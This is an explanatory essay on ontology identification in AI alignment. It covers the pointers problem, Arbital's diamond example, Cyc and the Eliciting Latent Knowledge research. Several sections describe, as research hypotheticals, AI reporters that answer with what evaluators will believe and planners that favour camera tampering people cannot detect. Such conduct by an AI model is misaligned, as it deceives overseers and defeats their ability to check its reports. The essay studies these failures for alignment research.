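# Ontology identification: what training solves for AI capability and what it leaves open for alignment

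## What an AI system's ontology is and why its goals depend on it

Ontology identification is the problem of finding which parts of an AI system's internal model of the world correspond to the things people mean and care about. A system's ontology is the set of concepts in which it represents the world. Programmers give a traditional chess program its ontology of pieces, squares and moves. A large language model learns whatever concepts help it predict text, and nobody has a full list of them. The problem arises in AI alignment, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend, because a goal has to refer to something the system represents. For example, an instruction to keep a patient alive can guide a system only if something inside the system represents the patient.

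### World models and latent variables

A woman comes home late and sees her flatmate's shoes in the hall and a strip of light under a bedroom door. She concludes that her flatmate is in, so she lowers her voice, and she expects to hear the shower at seven. She observed only colours and shapes, and inferred her flatmate's presence from them. Statisticians call a quantity that is inferred from observations, but not directly observed, a latent variable. Her world model is whatever in her head lets her make such predictions, including predictions about rooms she can't see into. The latent variable is useful because it explains both the shoes and the light with one fact, and lets her predict the shower as well.

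Neural networks get their world models from a procedure called gradient descent. A network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it, the parameters, often billions of them. In a language model, text enters as numbers, each layer of the calculation turns those into further numbers, and the final layer gives a probability for every possible next word. The numbers in between are the network's activations. During training, a program compares the prediction with the word that really came next, scores the error, and computes for each parameter whether nudging it upward would make the error larger or smaller. Then it nudges all of them at once:

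θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of parameters, L(θ) is the error, ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes (how fast the error rises as each parameter rises), and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over a very large amount of text.

The formula has no term for flatmates, but how a story with those shoes and that light continues depends on whether the flatmate is in. Computing something like that fact helps a network predict the story better, so the nudges push the network towards computing it. If the network does end up with such a quantity, it is somewhere among the activations, perhaps spread over thousands of them. A researcher who looks inside will find long lists of decimals, with no label to identify that quantity.

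### Goals refer to things that no sensor reads

Suppose the woman is worried and wants her flatmate to be home safe. A recording of someone moving about behind the bedroom door would reassure her, but it would not bring her flatmate home safe.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *The Pointers Problem*, built a general difficulty out of cases like this. He treats a person as a textbook decision-maker with a causal model over a set of variables X and a utility function u, which gives a score to each way the variables might turn out. The person picks the action A that maximises

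E[u(X) | do(A)]

which is the score she expects if she takes that action. Most of the variables in X are latent. Trees, cars and other people's moods are all things that people infer, so utility is mostly a function of latent variables and hardly at all of the light that reaches anyone's eyes.

People care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates of them. Someone may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be living happily, and may never learn whether he is. People also care about strangers whom their choices will never affect, so even a complete record of their behaviour couldn't show how much they care. Yet they don't care about molecules as such, and people had values long before anybody had heard of quantum fields. Some of the things people care about may not even exist. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the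 ghosts to be happy, rather than to believe that they are, so if there are no ghosts, a helpful machine has nothing to improve.

He also describes how a reasonable-looking way of teaching values goes wrong. An AI system shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one of those worlds, a genocide is under way in a remote country. If the pictures miss it, the person ranks that world as high as the others. If a picture includes a news broadcast about mass graves, the person ranks it low. The system can fit those rankings well by concluding that people dislike news of mass graves, and can then steer towards killings that stay out of the news. Having the person rank actions instead doesn't help much, because people can't foresee everything an action would lead to. Their model of the world also can't represent some actions at all, just as a premodern thinker's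 couldn't have represented genetic engineering.

If the system plans with the human's model of the world, it inherits the human's mistakes, but if it plans with a better model of its own, the variables that human utility takes as inputs may not exist in that model. The pointers problem is to specify which variables in the world, or in another model of the world, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth thinks some correspondences exist. The concept of a tree picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree yields information about others, so even an alien with a very different world model would have reason to notice the pattern. But trees are an easy case, and the argument doesn't guarantee that concepts like dignity or consent have such correspondences.

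### The diamond example

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covered much of early alignment theory, uses a goal that is easier to define than happiness, which is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The entry also assumes the designer has unlimited computing power, so any difficulty that remains can't be due to vague values or a lack of computing power.

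AIXI is an idealised agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every computer program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs a sequence of predicted sensor readings and rewards. It gives the most weight to the programs that have predicted best so far, and acts to maximise expected reward. If the sensor is a webcam, each program predicts the bits the webcam will send.

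To make AIXI pursue diamonds instead of reward, the designer needs a function that takes any one of these programs and returns the number of diamonds in the world. The designer has no starting point for writing this function, because only the program's outputs have a known meaning. AIXI matches those outputs against the bits from the webcam. A successful program might contain a simulation accurate to the last atom, in a format that nobody knows. It could instead be something much stranger, as in Arbital's example of a program that simulates a different universe, finds a superintelligent civilisation that has evolved there, and gives that civilisation a motive to forecast AIXI's webcam. To count diamonds, the function would then have to decode the universe, locate the civilisation, read its thoughts, and find a concept of diamond among them, if there is one.

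AIXI can maximise pictures of diamonds, since they are bits from the webcam, but this is no substitute for maximising actual diamonds, because AIXI could take control of the webcam and show itself pictures.

So the entry tries restricting the hypotheses. Suppose every hypothesis must be a universe of classical atoms, roughly as a physicist of 1900 might have imagined it, in which a carbon atom is always an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it bonds to. The designer can then write the goal in one line, as a count of the type-6 objects whose list holds exactly four other type-6 objects. The function runs on any future the agent can consider. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic, and it can easily find diamonds in its own model.

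The agent still fails, because our universe isn't made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that its physics was wrong, because none of its hypotheses contains the right physics. Its simplest remaining explanation is that a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside this imaginary computer, and it's hard to guess how that would make it behave in our universe. According to the entry, an agent that gives zero probability to every universe of quarks behaves just like one that doesn't care what happens in such a universe.

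A person in the same position would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital calls this utility rebinding, and according to the entry, nobody had even a candidate formula for it. Rebinding is needed when a goal's terms have no clear meaning in the agent's improved model, a situation that de Blanc (2011) named an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. Rebinding also involves judgement. An agent that has learned about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which is heavier but forms the same bonds, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this with people deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, whose minds have some but not all of the parts of a human mind.

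AIXI-atomic and the AIXI variant illustrate two separate difficulties. The first is unknown substrate. AIXI-atomic fails because its designers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of. The second is unknown representation, where the designers may know what a diamond is but not how to find one in the agent's model, so the AIXI variant fails at the outset. Unknown representation is the more pressing difficulty for neural networks, because chemists settled the structure of diamond long ago, but training gives designers no guide to what a network's activations represent. Arbital similarly predicted that an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and so break any link between the old representation and its goal, long before it discovered new physics.

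### Hand-built concepts and their decline

The problem of unknown representation would hardly arise if people wrote an AI system's ontology themselves. For decades, some AI researchers thought they would have to, for reasons unconnected with alignment. The most ambitious attempt was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began in 1984 to write down common sense in formal logic. They wanted to include the obvious knowledge that encyclopedias leave out, such as that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

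In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) explained why he hadn't waited for machines to learn such things. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" refers to the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. Lenat held that statistics about words could not settle such cases, but that anyone who knows a little about police and demonstrators could settle them easily. He thought learning also required prior knowledge, since a learner picks up new things at the edge of what it already knows. He concluded that people would have to write the first million axioms by hand, and that machine reading and machine learning could gather the rest from the mid-1990s.

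By 1995, Cyc had its million axioms, covering about a hundred thousand concepts, after a person-century of work. By 2021, according to *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021), it held around 1.5 million concepts and 25 million rules and assertions. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, counted 2,000 person-years of labour. Cyc never reached the stage at which it would educate itself. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the project's cost at 200 million dollars and judges the whole project a failure. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, are more favourable. They note that work on Cyc continues, but grant that much of the progress on jobs Lenat had intended for it, such as machine translation and speech understanding, came from neural networks, automated agents and large databases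 of facts. They still want a store of knowledge that people can inspect and verify, because the knowledge in a language model is mostly implicit and comes without formal guarantees.

That complaint points to an advantage Cyc had over trained networks. Cyc can print every step behind an answer, along with the source of each fact it used. People had to write each of its basic terms, but as a result, a goal about diamonds could simply refer to the term for diamond.

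In *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) argued that the drawbacks of building human knowledge into AI systems always outweigh the benefits. A chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search and self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton argued that built-in knowledge helps for a while and then stops helping, whereas search and learning keep improving as computation gets cheaper. He thought designers shouldn't build in even basic concepts such as space, objects or other agents, only methods that can discover them.

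Sutton's evidence is a handful of episodes that he chose himself, and he notes that vision networks keep some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same pattern detector across the whole image. On general knowledge of the world, developments since 2019 have supported his view. But his essay is about performance. He expects the contents of minds to be endlessly complex and wants machines to discover them on their own. If he is right and machines do this, the result will be capable systems whose concepts nobody wrote down.

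### The split claim

The Arbital entry is about how to tie an AI's goal to its model of the world and keep it tied as the model changes. It sets aside the task of building efficient predictive models from sensory data and searching them for useful actions, which it treats as the entire problem of general AI. It does not claim that AI needs a theory of ontologies to work.

The entry does identify a gap in the theory of how agents model the world. A realistic agent would think about wings when designing an aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry, and nobody had a formal account of how to reason with probabilities across such levels, even given infinite computing power. But Arbital's purpose in seeking that account was to help define goals that could still apply when the agent's model changed. Its proposal for a "transparent prior" has the same purpose. The prior would restrict the agent's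 hypotheses to some rich language of objects and causes, so programmers who understood the language could search the agent's list of categories and find diamond at, say, number 803,844. Gradient descent has instead produced systems that predict well but have no such list to search.

An early commenter on the entry objected that the diamond example tempts people to specify by hand what a diamond is, a strategy that everyone already regarded as a dead end for real goals. The commenter expected that a system that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same ordinary learning to carry the concept over into new physics. According to the entry, however, a system that is supposed to consult its programmers when in doubt must first locate them in its model, so the original problem could recur in identifying the programmers.

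Much the same disagreement now exists about neural networks. It centers on what may be called the split claim, that training for capability produces a system's world model but leaves unsolved the problem of translating between the system's learned concepts and human ones.

Those who accept the claim point to problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, or training a system to report what it knows, including about matters people cannot check. Some critics answer that a system learns most of the translation along with the world model. Others doubt that training produces a world model as settled as the claim assumes. If they are right, there may be no finished ontology to translate.

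## The case that training supplies the world model and leaves the translation open

People can improve a network's world model without understanding it. Suppose a network predicts that a security camera will show an empty corridor, but the camera shows a burglar. Gradient descent can use that error to correct the network, whether or not anyone knows how the network represents burglars. But to train the network to report in English whether there was a burglary, a person has to mark its answers. She may be wrong about the burglaries that matter most, the ones in which the burglar made the camera show an empty corridor.

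The strongest argument that training supplies the world model but leaves the translation open is that the two depend on different sources of correction. Prediction errors correct the world model throughout training, even on matters nobody understands, as long as those matters affect something a sensor records. But people can correct the translation only where they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Larger networks and more data let a system predict more, but they don't by themselves help people check the translation in more cases.

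### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, turns this asymmetry into a research problem. Its example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with a camera and a large array of sensors and moving parts. People can't operate the parts well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system does it. One component, the predictor, takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record next. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor. People, or a model trained to imitate their judgement, evaluate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the sequence whose video looks best.

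Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief swap it for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the resulting video looks the same. A search that compares only the videos won't favor the sequences that keep the diamond safe. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because people would then be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

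The predictor has information that would settle the matter, because it can't correctly predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond after the theft unless its calculation somehow takes account of the fake or the picture. In that sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. The three researchers have no formal definition of such knowledge. Their working test is that some feature of the computation reliably tracks the fact, and that the predictions are good partly because it does. They also restrict themselves to questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room after a thief has walked off with it. They leave aside debatable cases, such as whether the diamond is still there after someone has spent years replacing its atoms one at a time.

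"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers adding a second component, the reporter, which gets at this information by reading the predictor's activations and answering questions in English. People can train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault and anyone watching the video can see what happened. The hope is that it will also answer honestly in hard cases. The report finds this plausible at first sight, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on and the natural way to answer may be to put that into words.

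### Two reporters with the same training score

To find out how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, plus the probability of each variable's values given its causes. Anyone who knows the values of some variables can use the network to calculate probabilities for the rest. In their example, the human's network has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network instead has a variable for every point in space, which records what is at that point.

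A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. It searches the points until it finds the diamond, then answers with whichever of the human's options covers that point. If the predictor's variables place the diamond in a van, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, whatever the camera shows.

A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, calculates what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. When the video would fool a person, the answer is wrong. A search guided by these answers would favour tampering that people can't detect, which is the problem the reporter was supposed to solve.

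An example with invented numbers shows why training might not separate the two reporters. The training set has 1,000 videos without tampering. In some the diamond stays put, and in others a thief openly carries it away. Both reporters answer correctly for all 1,000. They disagree on all 100 cases of undetectable tampering, where the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, and none of those cases is in the training set.

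| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in 1,000 cases without tampering | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct answers in 100 tampering cases | 100 | 0 |
| Matches with a viewer's labels in all 1,100 cases | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Length of the reporter when the predictor is large | 4 million bits | 2 million bits |

Adding the tampering cases to the training set makes the problem worse if a person labels them by watching the videos, because she will label all 100 as safe. The human simulator matches every label, while the direct translator fails to match these 100, so training favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such labelling mistakes aside. They assume perfect labels and look for something else that could make training favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the labels equally well.

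One obvious way to favour the direct translator over the human simulator is to penalise a reporter for its length in bits. Suppose each million bits counts as much as one wrong answer, and the reporter with the lowest total wins. The human simulator has to contain a person's entire model of the world and a way to draw conclusions from it, which might take 2 million bits. The direct translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. If there are 400 concepts and each definition takes 1,000 bits, the total is 400,000 bits. The length penalty is then 0.4 for the direct translator and 2 for the human simulator, so the direct translator wins.

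But the human simulator's length depends on the human, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while the definitions in the direct translator may get longer. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that uses low-level physics and a reporter that has to output the number of people in a room. Each layer between the two descriptions, from rigid bodies to molecules to atoms to fields, can lengthen the definition of a person. If the average definition grows to 10,000 bits, the direct translator takes 4 million bits and loses by 4 to 2, so the penalty selects the reporter it was meant to exclude. Correct labels for three of the tampering cases would reverse the result, since the human simulator would score 5, but people don't have reliable labels for undetectable tampering.

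Designers could also train a separate reporter for each question, which helps a great deal in the example. A direct translator that answers only questions about the diamond might need a single definition of 10,000 bits, while the human simulator would still need most of the human model. Christiano and colleagues reply that there is no obvious limit to how long one definition could become. They grant that their physics example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. The argument therefore shows that a simplicity penalty can fail, but whether it fails for a given network depends on how far that network's concepts are from human ones.

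### Why people may not be able to supply better labels

If correct labels for a few hard cases could settle the matter, they seem worth some trouble to get. A person could operate the vault herself, try to fool the people watching, and then label the videos correctly because she knows what she did. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws and she exploits one of them. A viewer who thinks of only a few others will miss the trick, and so will a reporter that simulates that viewer.

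But a reporter could pass again by simulating a more careful viewer who checks all hundred flaws. It would then give wrong answers only when the AI used something no human knows about. As an example, Christiano and colleagues suggest an effect in transistors that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

People could learn about transistors, perhaps with AI assistants that speed up research. To give this idea its best chance, Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and work well. Their counterexample is that gradient descent may still be more efficient than science. Gradient descent makes whatever parameter changes improve the predictions, while scientists change their picture of the world in ways they can follow. The two processes are so different that they may not reach the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. In their example,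 a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train than a future version of AlphaFold, the network that predicts the shapes of proteins.

The amount of computation matters because the aim is a method that needs only slightly more than training the AI without it. If safety requires much more, developers have an incentive to go without it. Within that limit, people might never come to understand the world as well as the predictor does. A reporter that simulates the best-informed people possible within the limit would answer every training question correctly but miss an attack that those people couldn't understand.

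This counterexample connects the split between world model and translation to how networks learn. Gradient descent can use an effective calculation that nobody understands, so a model can become capable before anyone has a theory of concepts. For the same reason, the world model can exceed the understanding of the people who grade the translation. The researchers say only that this is plausible. They acknowledge that someone might defeat the counterexample by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can.

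Another proposal is to use gradient descent to improve the human's model directly. It would find the change that makes human predictions most accurate, and people would then reason with the changed model. Ideally, the new model would add facts about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. In the worst case, the most accurate model would drop those variables or change what they mean, and a change in meaning would be worse if nobody noticed it. People could then predict videos very well but couldn't label anything except the videos.

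This leaves the problem of ontology identification. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the AI's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not resemble any concept a person would recognise. They consider the usual example, a mismatch in physics where people think in solid objects and an AI thinks in atoms, unlikely and easier to translate than other cases if it did occur. A system might also use higher-level concepts than ours. For example, it might forecast events from principles about how ideas spread through a society, without referring to what individual people believe or want. In the language models of 2021, they saw some computations they could recognise and many they couldn't. They thought it possible that such models used mostly human concepts, and also possible that part of the models' thinking was alien and had no short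 explanation.

Even the worst case might have a solution, because understanding a finished model may take less work than discovering it. Suppose aliens who were simulating our universe gave us the code, along with a program that turned it into video. Without help, humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules. With the code, people might match it to the everyday world in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they found it. But Christiano and colleagues wanted a description of how people would recognise a correct match for any model, and they didn't have one.

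### How much of the difficulty is a matter of concepts

Researchers have also tried several other ways to favour the direct translator, including a penalty on computing time. This penalty looks promising because the human simulator has to work through the human model for every question, while the direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. But the direct translator has this advantage only if the training questions are hard enough for the human simulator and not too hard for the direct translator. Both might fail on a question about an encrypted message, for example.

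Designers could instead reward reporters for answering early in the predictor's calculation. A direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, whereas a human simulator normally can't answer until the predictor has worked out what the video will show. This can fail if a thief rigs the camera first and steals the diamond only if he is sure that nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor can calculate that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will take it. A human simulator that uses this early prediction can therefore answer before a direct translator.

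These failures don't show that ordinary training is likely to produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues use a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other looks for a coherent case, however improbable, where it fails. One such case defeats the proposal. They chose this standard because they feared that methods that work on today's systems could quickly break down in more capable ones. Their results therefore address whether any known method is guaranteed to work, and don't estimate how often the simplest method would fail.

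They were also fairly hopeful. Christiano gave about even odds that the worst-case problem is solvable, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. They thought mismatched concepts were only part of the problem. A predictor might also contain learned processes that pursue their own goals, and the researchers had only a rough plan for dealing with those. They couldn't say whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge.

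### Impossibility results without a mismatch of concepts

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) found that a serious difficulty remains even when the human and the AI share all their concepts. They represent training using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with added variables for decisions and rewards. In one example, an AI uses reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed to answer questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, but the developers don't observe it, so they can't base a reward directly on whether the sun was shining.

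The proofs assume that the AI's model contains the same variables as the real environment, that each question clearly refers to one of them, and that the AI isn't mistaken about what it observes. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if the AI's own model gives no other value a higher probability:

Pr_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every ŷ

An answer is truthful if it states the actual value. A football referee who relies on a linesman with 99% accuracy and repeats one of the linesman's wrong calls is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an AI with enough capability and information. Under those conditions, rewarding true answers looks like a good way to train an honest system.

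In practice, an evaluator decides which answers count as true, and training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess. An evaluation simulator is an agent that answers with whatever the evaluator will believe. A human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person. The theorems concern robustly capable agents, which maximise expected reward under every condition in some set.

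Theorem 5.1 covers training in which the evaluator makes learnable mistakes. A mistake is learnable when the AI's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. If the evaluator makes such a mistake under any of the training conditions, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, and so is dishonest. This is because a robustly capable agent takes the option that earns more reward, and agreeing with the evaluator earns more than contradicting it. The 100 tampering cases in the invented example have this effect once a viewer has labelled them as safe. Random slips don't, because the AI can't predict them.

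The theorem holds for almost all environments with one decision and one reward, under two further conditions. The first is that no single policy is best in every state of the environment. The second is that the AI's answer doesn't change anything that in turn affects the reward. Training on recorded videos meets the second condition, but training in which the answers determine what the vault does next may not.

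Theorem 5.2, the main result, applies even if the evaluator is perfect throughout training. It requires only that the evaluator would make mistakes under some condition outside the training set, and that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training conditions. The strategy may then produce an evaluation simulator. For example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and all her labels are right. An agent that predicts whether the code is correct and an agent that predicts her label both have perfect records. Their predictions differ when someone submits code with a flaw too subtle for her to find. The proof generalises this example by constructing one goal that rewards the truth and another that rewards agreement with the evaluator, and showing that training on perfect evaluations doesn't distinguish between them.

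The result depends on how Friedl and colleagues define "indifferent". A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, the training algorithm may output either. The conclusion follows quickly from that definition if one of the equally capable agents is an evaluation simulator. In their abstract, they state the result more broadly, as ruling out certainty for any feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour. But the theorem doesn't apply to a strategy that rewards only behaviour if developers know that its learning algorithm favours honest agents. It also doesn't give the probability that training will produce the dishonest agent.

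This leaves developers several options. They might inspect a network's activations and reward it based on what they find, which Friedl and colleagues suggest as a research direction. They might learn enough about gradient descent to show that it tends to produce direct translators. They might restrict a system to conditions in which the evaluator is always right, or accept a good chance of honesty without a guarantee.

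Sharing all the variables would also make a simplicity penalty more useful. If the predictor already has a variable for where the diamond is, the direct translator only has to look it up, which should take far fewer bits than simulating a person. As the concepts diverge, the translator needs a long definition instead, and its advantage can disappear. Behaviour alone can leave the choice between the two reporters open even when all the concepts are shared, and a mismatch can make the simplicity penalty, one of the more natural ways to choose, less effective. Friedl and colleagues add that a mismatch might make honesty hard even to define, since it isn't clear what an honest answer would be about something with no counterpart in the AI's model.

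### Concepts that depend on the mind that has them

None of this establishes how different an AI's concepts will be from ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the most important concepts will differ the most, and in 2022 he described the thoughts of an AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, guessed that this question accounts for most of the difference between his own views and Yudkowsky's. He reads Yudkowsky as rejecting the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that most capable learners arrive at largely the same high-level concepts. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky's position a 10 to 20% chance of being basically right. If it is, a faithful definition of a human concept would be very long in the AI's terms, and people would need great precision to instil the concept.

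Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a more graded view. He expected an AI's concepts to match human ones noticeably for purely predictive matters, and wouldn't be surprised to find that it had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less agreement about actions and what they make possible, and the least about reflective concepts, which depend on the mind that uses them. His example was "easy to understand", which depends partly on who is trying to understand. An AI that has nothing like effort might sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky considered human values heavily reflective, along with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction.

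On this view, the diamond is a poor guide to the rest of the problem. In the same discussion, a commenter who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, recalled thinking at the time that ontology identification was hard and critical, while Yudkowsky seemed more optimistic. The commenter said Yudkowsky thought work on AI capabilities would probably solve the problem along the way, because a concept such as carbon atoms in diamond is stable. Another commenter, Seth Herd, suggested that this optimism could be justified for diamonds but not for kindness.

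Others in the discussion questioned how much reflectiveness matters. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that people's minds differ too, so the problem seems to be one of degree, and asked why the gap between humans and AIs should be large enough to cause serious trouble. One answer was that human brains share roughly the same architecture, which an AI lacks. That is a reason to expect a larger gap, but it doesn't show how large.

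A stronger objection is that human minds are part of the world an AI has to predict. Ebenezer Dukakis thought he could learn what an intelligent alien species valued, or found easy to understand, without using the mental machinery he uses to reflect on himself. Lucius Bushnaq expected a system that predicts people well to represent their values fairly explicitly, because treating people as if they pursued goals is an efficient way to predict them. He thought this applied even to ideals that people profess but don't live up to. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps a person predict students' mistakes, and working out what people are aiming at might similarly help a system predict what they say about their ideals.

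This objection weakens the idea that an AI's world model will lack human values. It doesn't show that people could find those values in the model, or that the system would act on them. Bushnaq himself saw little reason to expect an AI's own values to be related to ours in a way we'd like. David Jilk made a similar point about science. An AI that couldn't understand human concepts at all couldn't read our books, and would have to rediscover physics through slow experiments. If it can learn our science, it can probably learn what we value as well, though Jilk granted that it might not adopt those values.

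An AI could also predict people without using their concepts. In the comments, Wentworth imagined an AI that models the whole world, including people, as quantum fields. It could pass an exam by calculating which marks on the paper would lead the examiner to give a high grade, without considering what the questions meant. He was playing devil's advocate and didn't expect real systems to work this way. The imagined AI is much like a human simulator, because it chooses its answers to get a certain reaction from a person.

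Ozzie Gooen asked what difference this would make if the AI could always work out what people would accept. Another commenter replied that it matters when nobody is there to check. While a person is present, the AI predicts their reaction and is corrected when it's wrong. When nobody is present, the reaction it would be predicting never happens, so the AI has to rely on whatever internal stand-in for human approval it picked up in training. That stand-in may match people's reactions in every case where someone was watching but differ from them elsewhere.

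Dukakis wasn't convinced. He thought someone could always be present, and that an AI trained to predict text would get constant practice at reading people's opinions off its model of them. He saw the remaining worry as the familiar one that a trained system might generalise badly to new conditions, so progress on generalisation would also be progress on this problem. Christiano and colleagues would also need less than a full translation of human values. They think it may be enough for an AI to answer plain questions, such as whether people are alive and whether the cameras show what is there, so that people stay safe and can decide later what they want. Most of those questions aren't reflective in Yudkowsky's sense, but undetectable tampering can still make it impossible for people to check the answers.

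## The case that the translation is mostly learned along with the world model

A toddler hears the word "dog" a few times and soon uses it for breeds she has never met. She couldn't learn so fast if she had to build the whole concept from those few occasions. Presumably she already had a rough concept of that kind of animal and only had to learn the word for it. People who are optimistic about ontology identification expect much the same of neural networks. If training for prediction already produces the concept, a few labelled examples might be enough to attach our word to it. Optimists disagree, though, about why the concept would be there and how much of the problem its presence would solve.

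### References that follow the physics

The early commenter on the Arbital entry thought that no serious proposal would fix an AI's goal in a hand-written vocabulary, the way AIXI-atomic's designers did. The proposals of the time defined an AI's behaviour directly in terms of its perceptions, and none required anyone to link the word "programmer" by hand to an object in the system's model. The system would have to learn from perception what the word refers to, starting with no knowledge of the world. If its model of physics later changed, it might not even need to relearn the reference, because its beliefs about what the word refers to would probably change along with its beliefs about what the world is made of.

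Something like this happened in chemistry. When chemists discovered that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, they didn't have to search for water in the new theory, because they had already been analysing the stuff in the flask. They accepted the theory partly because it explained how that stuff behaved. The commenter similarly expected a system's grasp of ordinary words to help it revise its physics.

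Six months later, the commenter still thought the objection was serious and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached it independently. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had responded in conversation by offering a subtler justification, but the commenter had never seen it written up. The commenter agreed that there seemed to be a real problem in getting an agent to care about things in the world, but thought the diamond story was a strange way to approach it.

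The objection works well against the problem of unknown substrate, because a reference that the system learned from experience doesn't have to break when carbon atoms turn out to have parts. But examples of a word don't fully determine what a system learns to connect with it. Arbital considers identifying diamonds as whatever causes a set of labelled pictures of diamonds. The stone helps cause each picture, but so do the light and the camera's electronics, and a system that identified diamonds with the electronics would accept a forged picture. The direct translator and the human simulator present the same difficulty, since both fit the examples that people can label.

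Stretching a concept to cover new cases also takes judgement, as with carbon-14. In the 1960s, ventilators were keeping hearts beating in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working. Earlier uses of the word "dead" didn't settle whether these patients were dead. Doctors and lawmakers had to decide, and they cared about the consequences, such as when a hospital could stop treatment or take organs for transplant. Some researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge have argued that people generally revise their concepts in this way when a situation is unfamiliar enough, so the revisions depend on their values. A system trained only on factual questions with clear answers has no examples of this process, so it could learn our present concepts perfectly and still extend them in ways we'd reject.

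In another early exchange, a critic raised a more general objection to working on ontologies. A researcher had sketched a system that would watch a person and infer her concepts, her goals in terms of those concepts, and her typical mistakes. It would then translate the goals into its own, better model of the world. The critic replied that inferring goals from flawed behaviour was probably hopeless, so designers would need a workaround. The workarounds the critic knew of defined everything in terms of human behaviour, so they avoided ontology identification too. The researcher came to agree in part, having already become pessimistic about the translation. If it wrongly marks even one possible future as good, an AI that searches through all of them may choose that one. A translation that is right about everything in ordinary life could therefore still be unsafe when used by a powerful planner.

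### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth's optimism rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, in most of the world, little of the detail in one place affects things far away, and a short summary captures the detail that does. For example, a football in flight contains a vast number of atoms, but almost nothing about them beyond the ball's position, speed and spin matters to a goalkeeper twenty metres away. The hypothesis also includes the claim that people have concepts for most of these summaries, and that other capable learners would arrive at them too, since a learner with limited memory does better to track the ball than the atoms. Wentworth and others have proved theorems about when the latent variables of two models must correspond, but whether real learners meet the conditions is an empirical question.

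In *Alignment By Default*, from August 2020, Wentworth considered what would happen if developers just continued to add data and computing power and keep whatever worked. He put the chance that this would produce an aligned AI at about 10%. In the process he imagined, a network first learns only to predict. Human values are a property of people rather than an object like a tree, but a good predictor has to model people. He thought it about 70% likely that a broad class of such networks would develop a simple embedding of human values, meaning a compact internal representation that further training could easily use.

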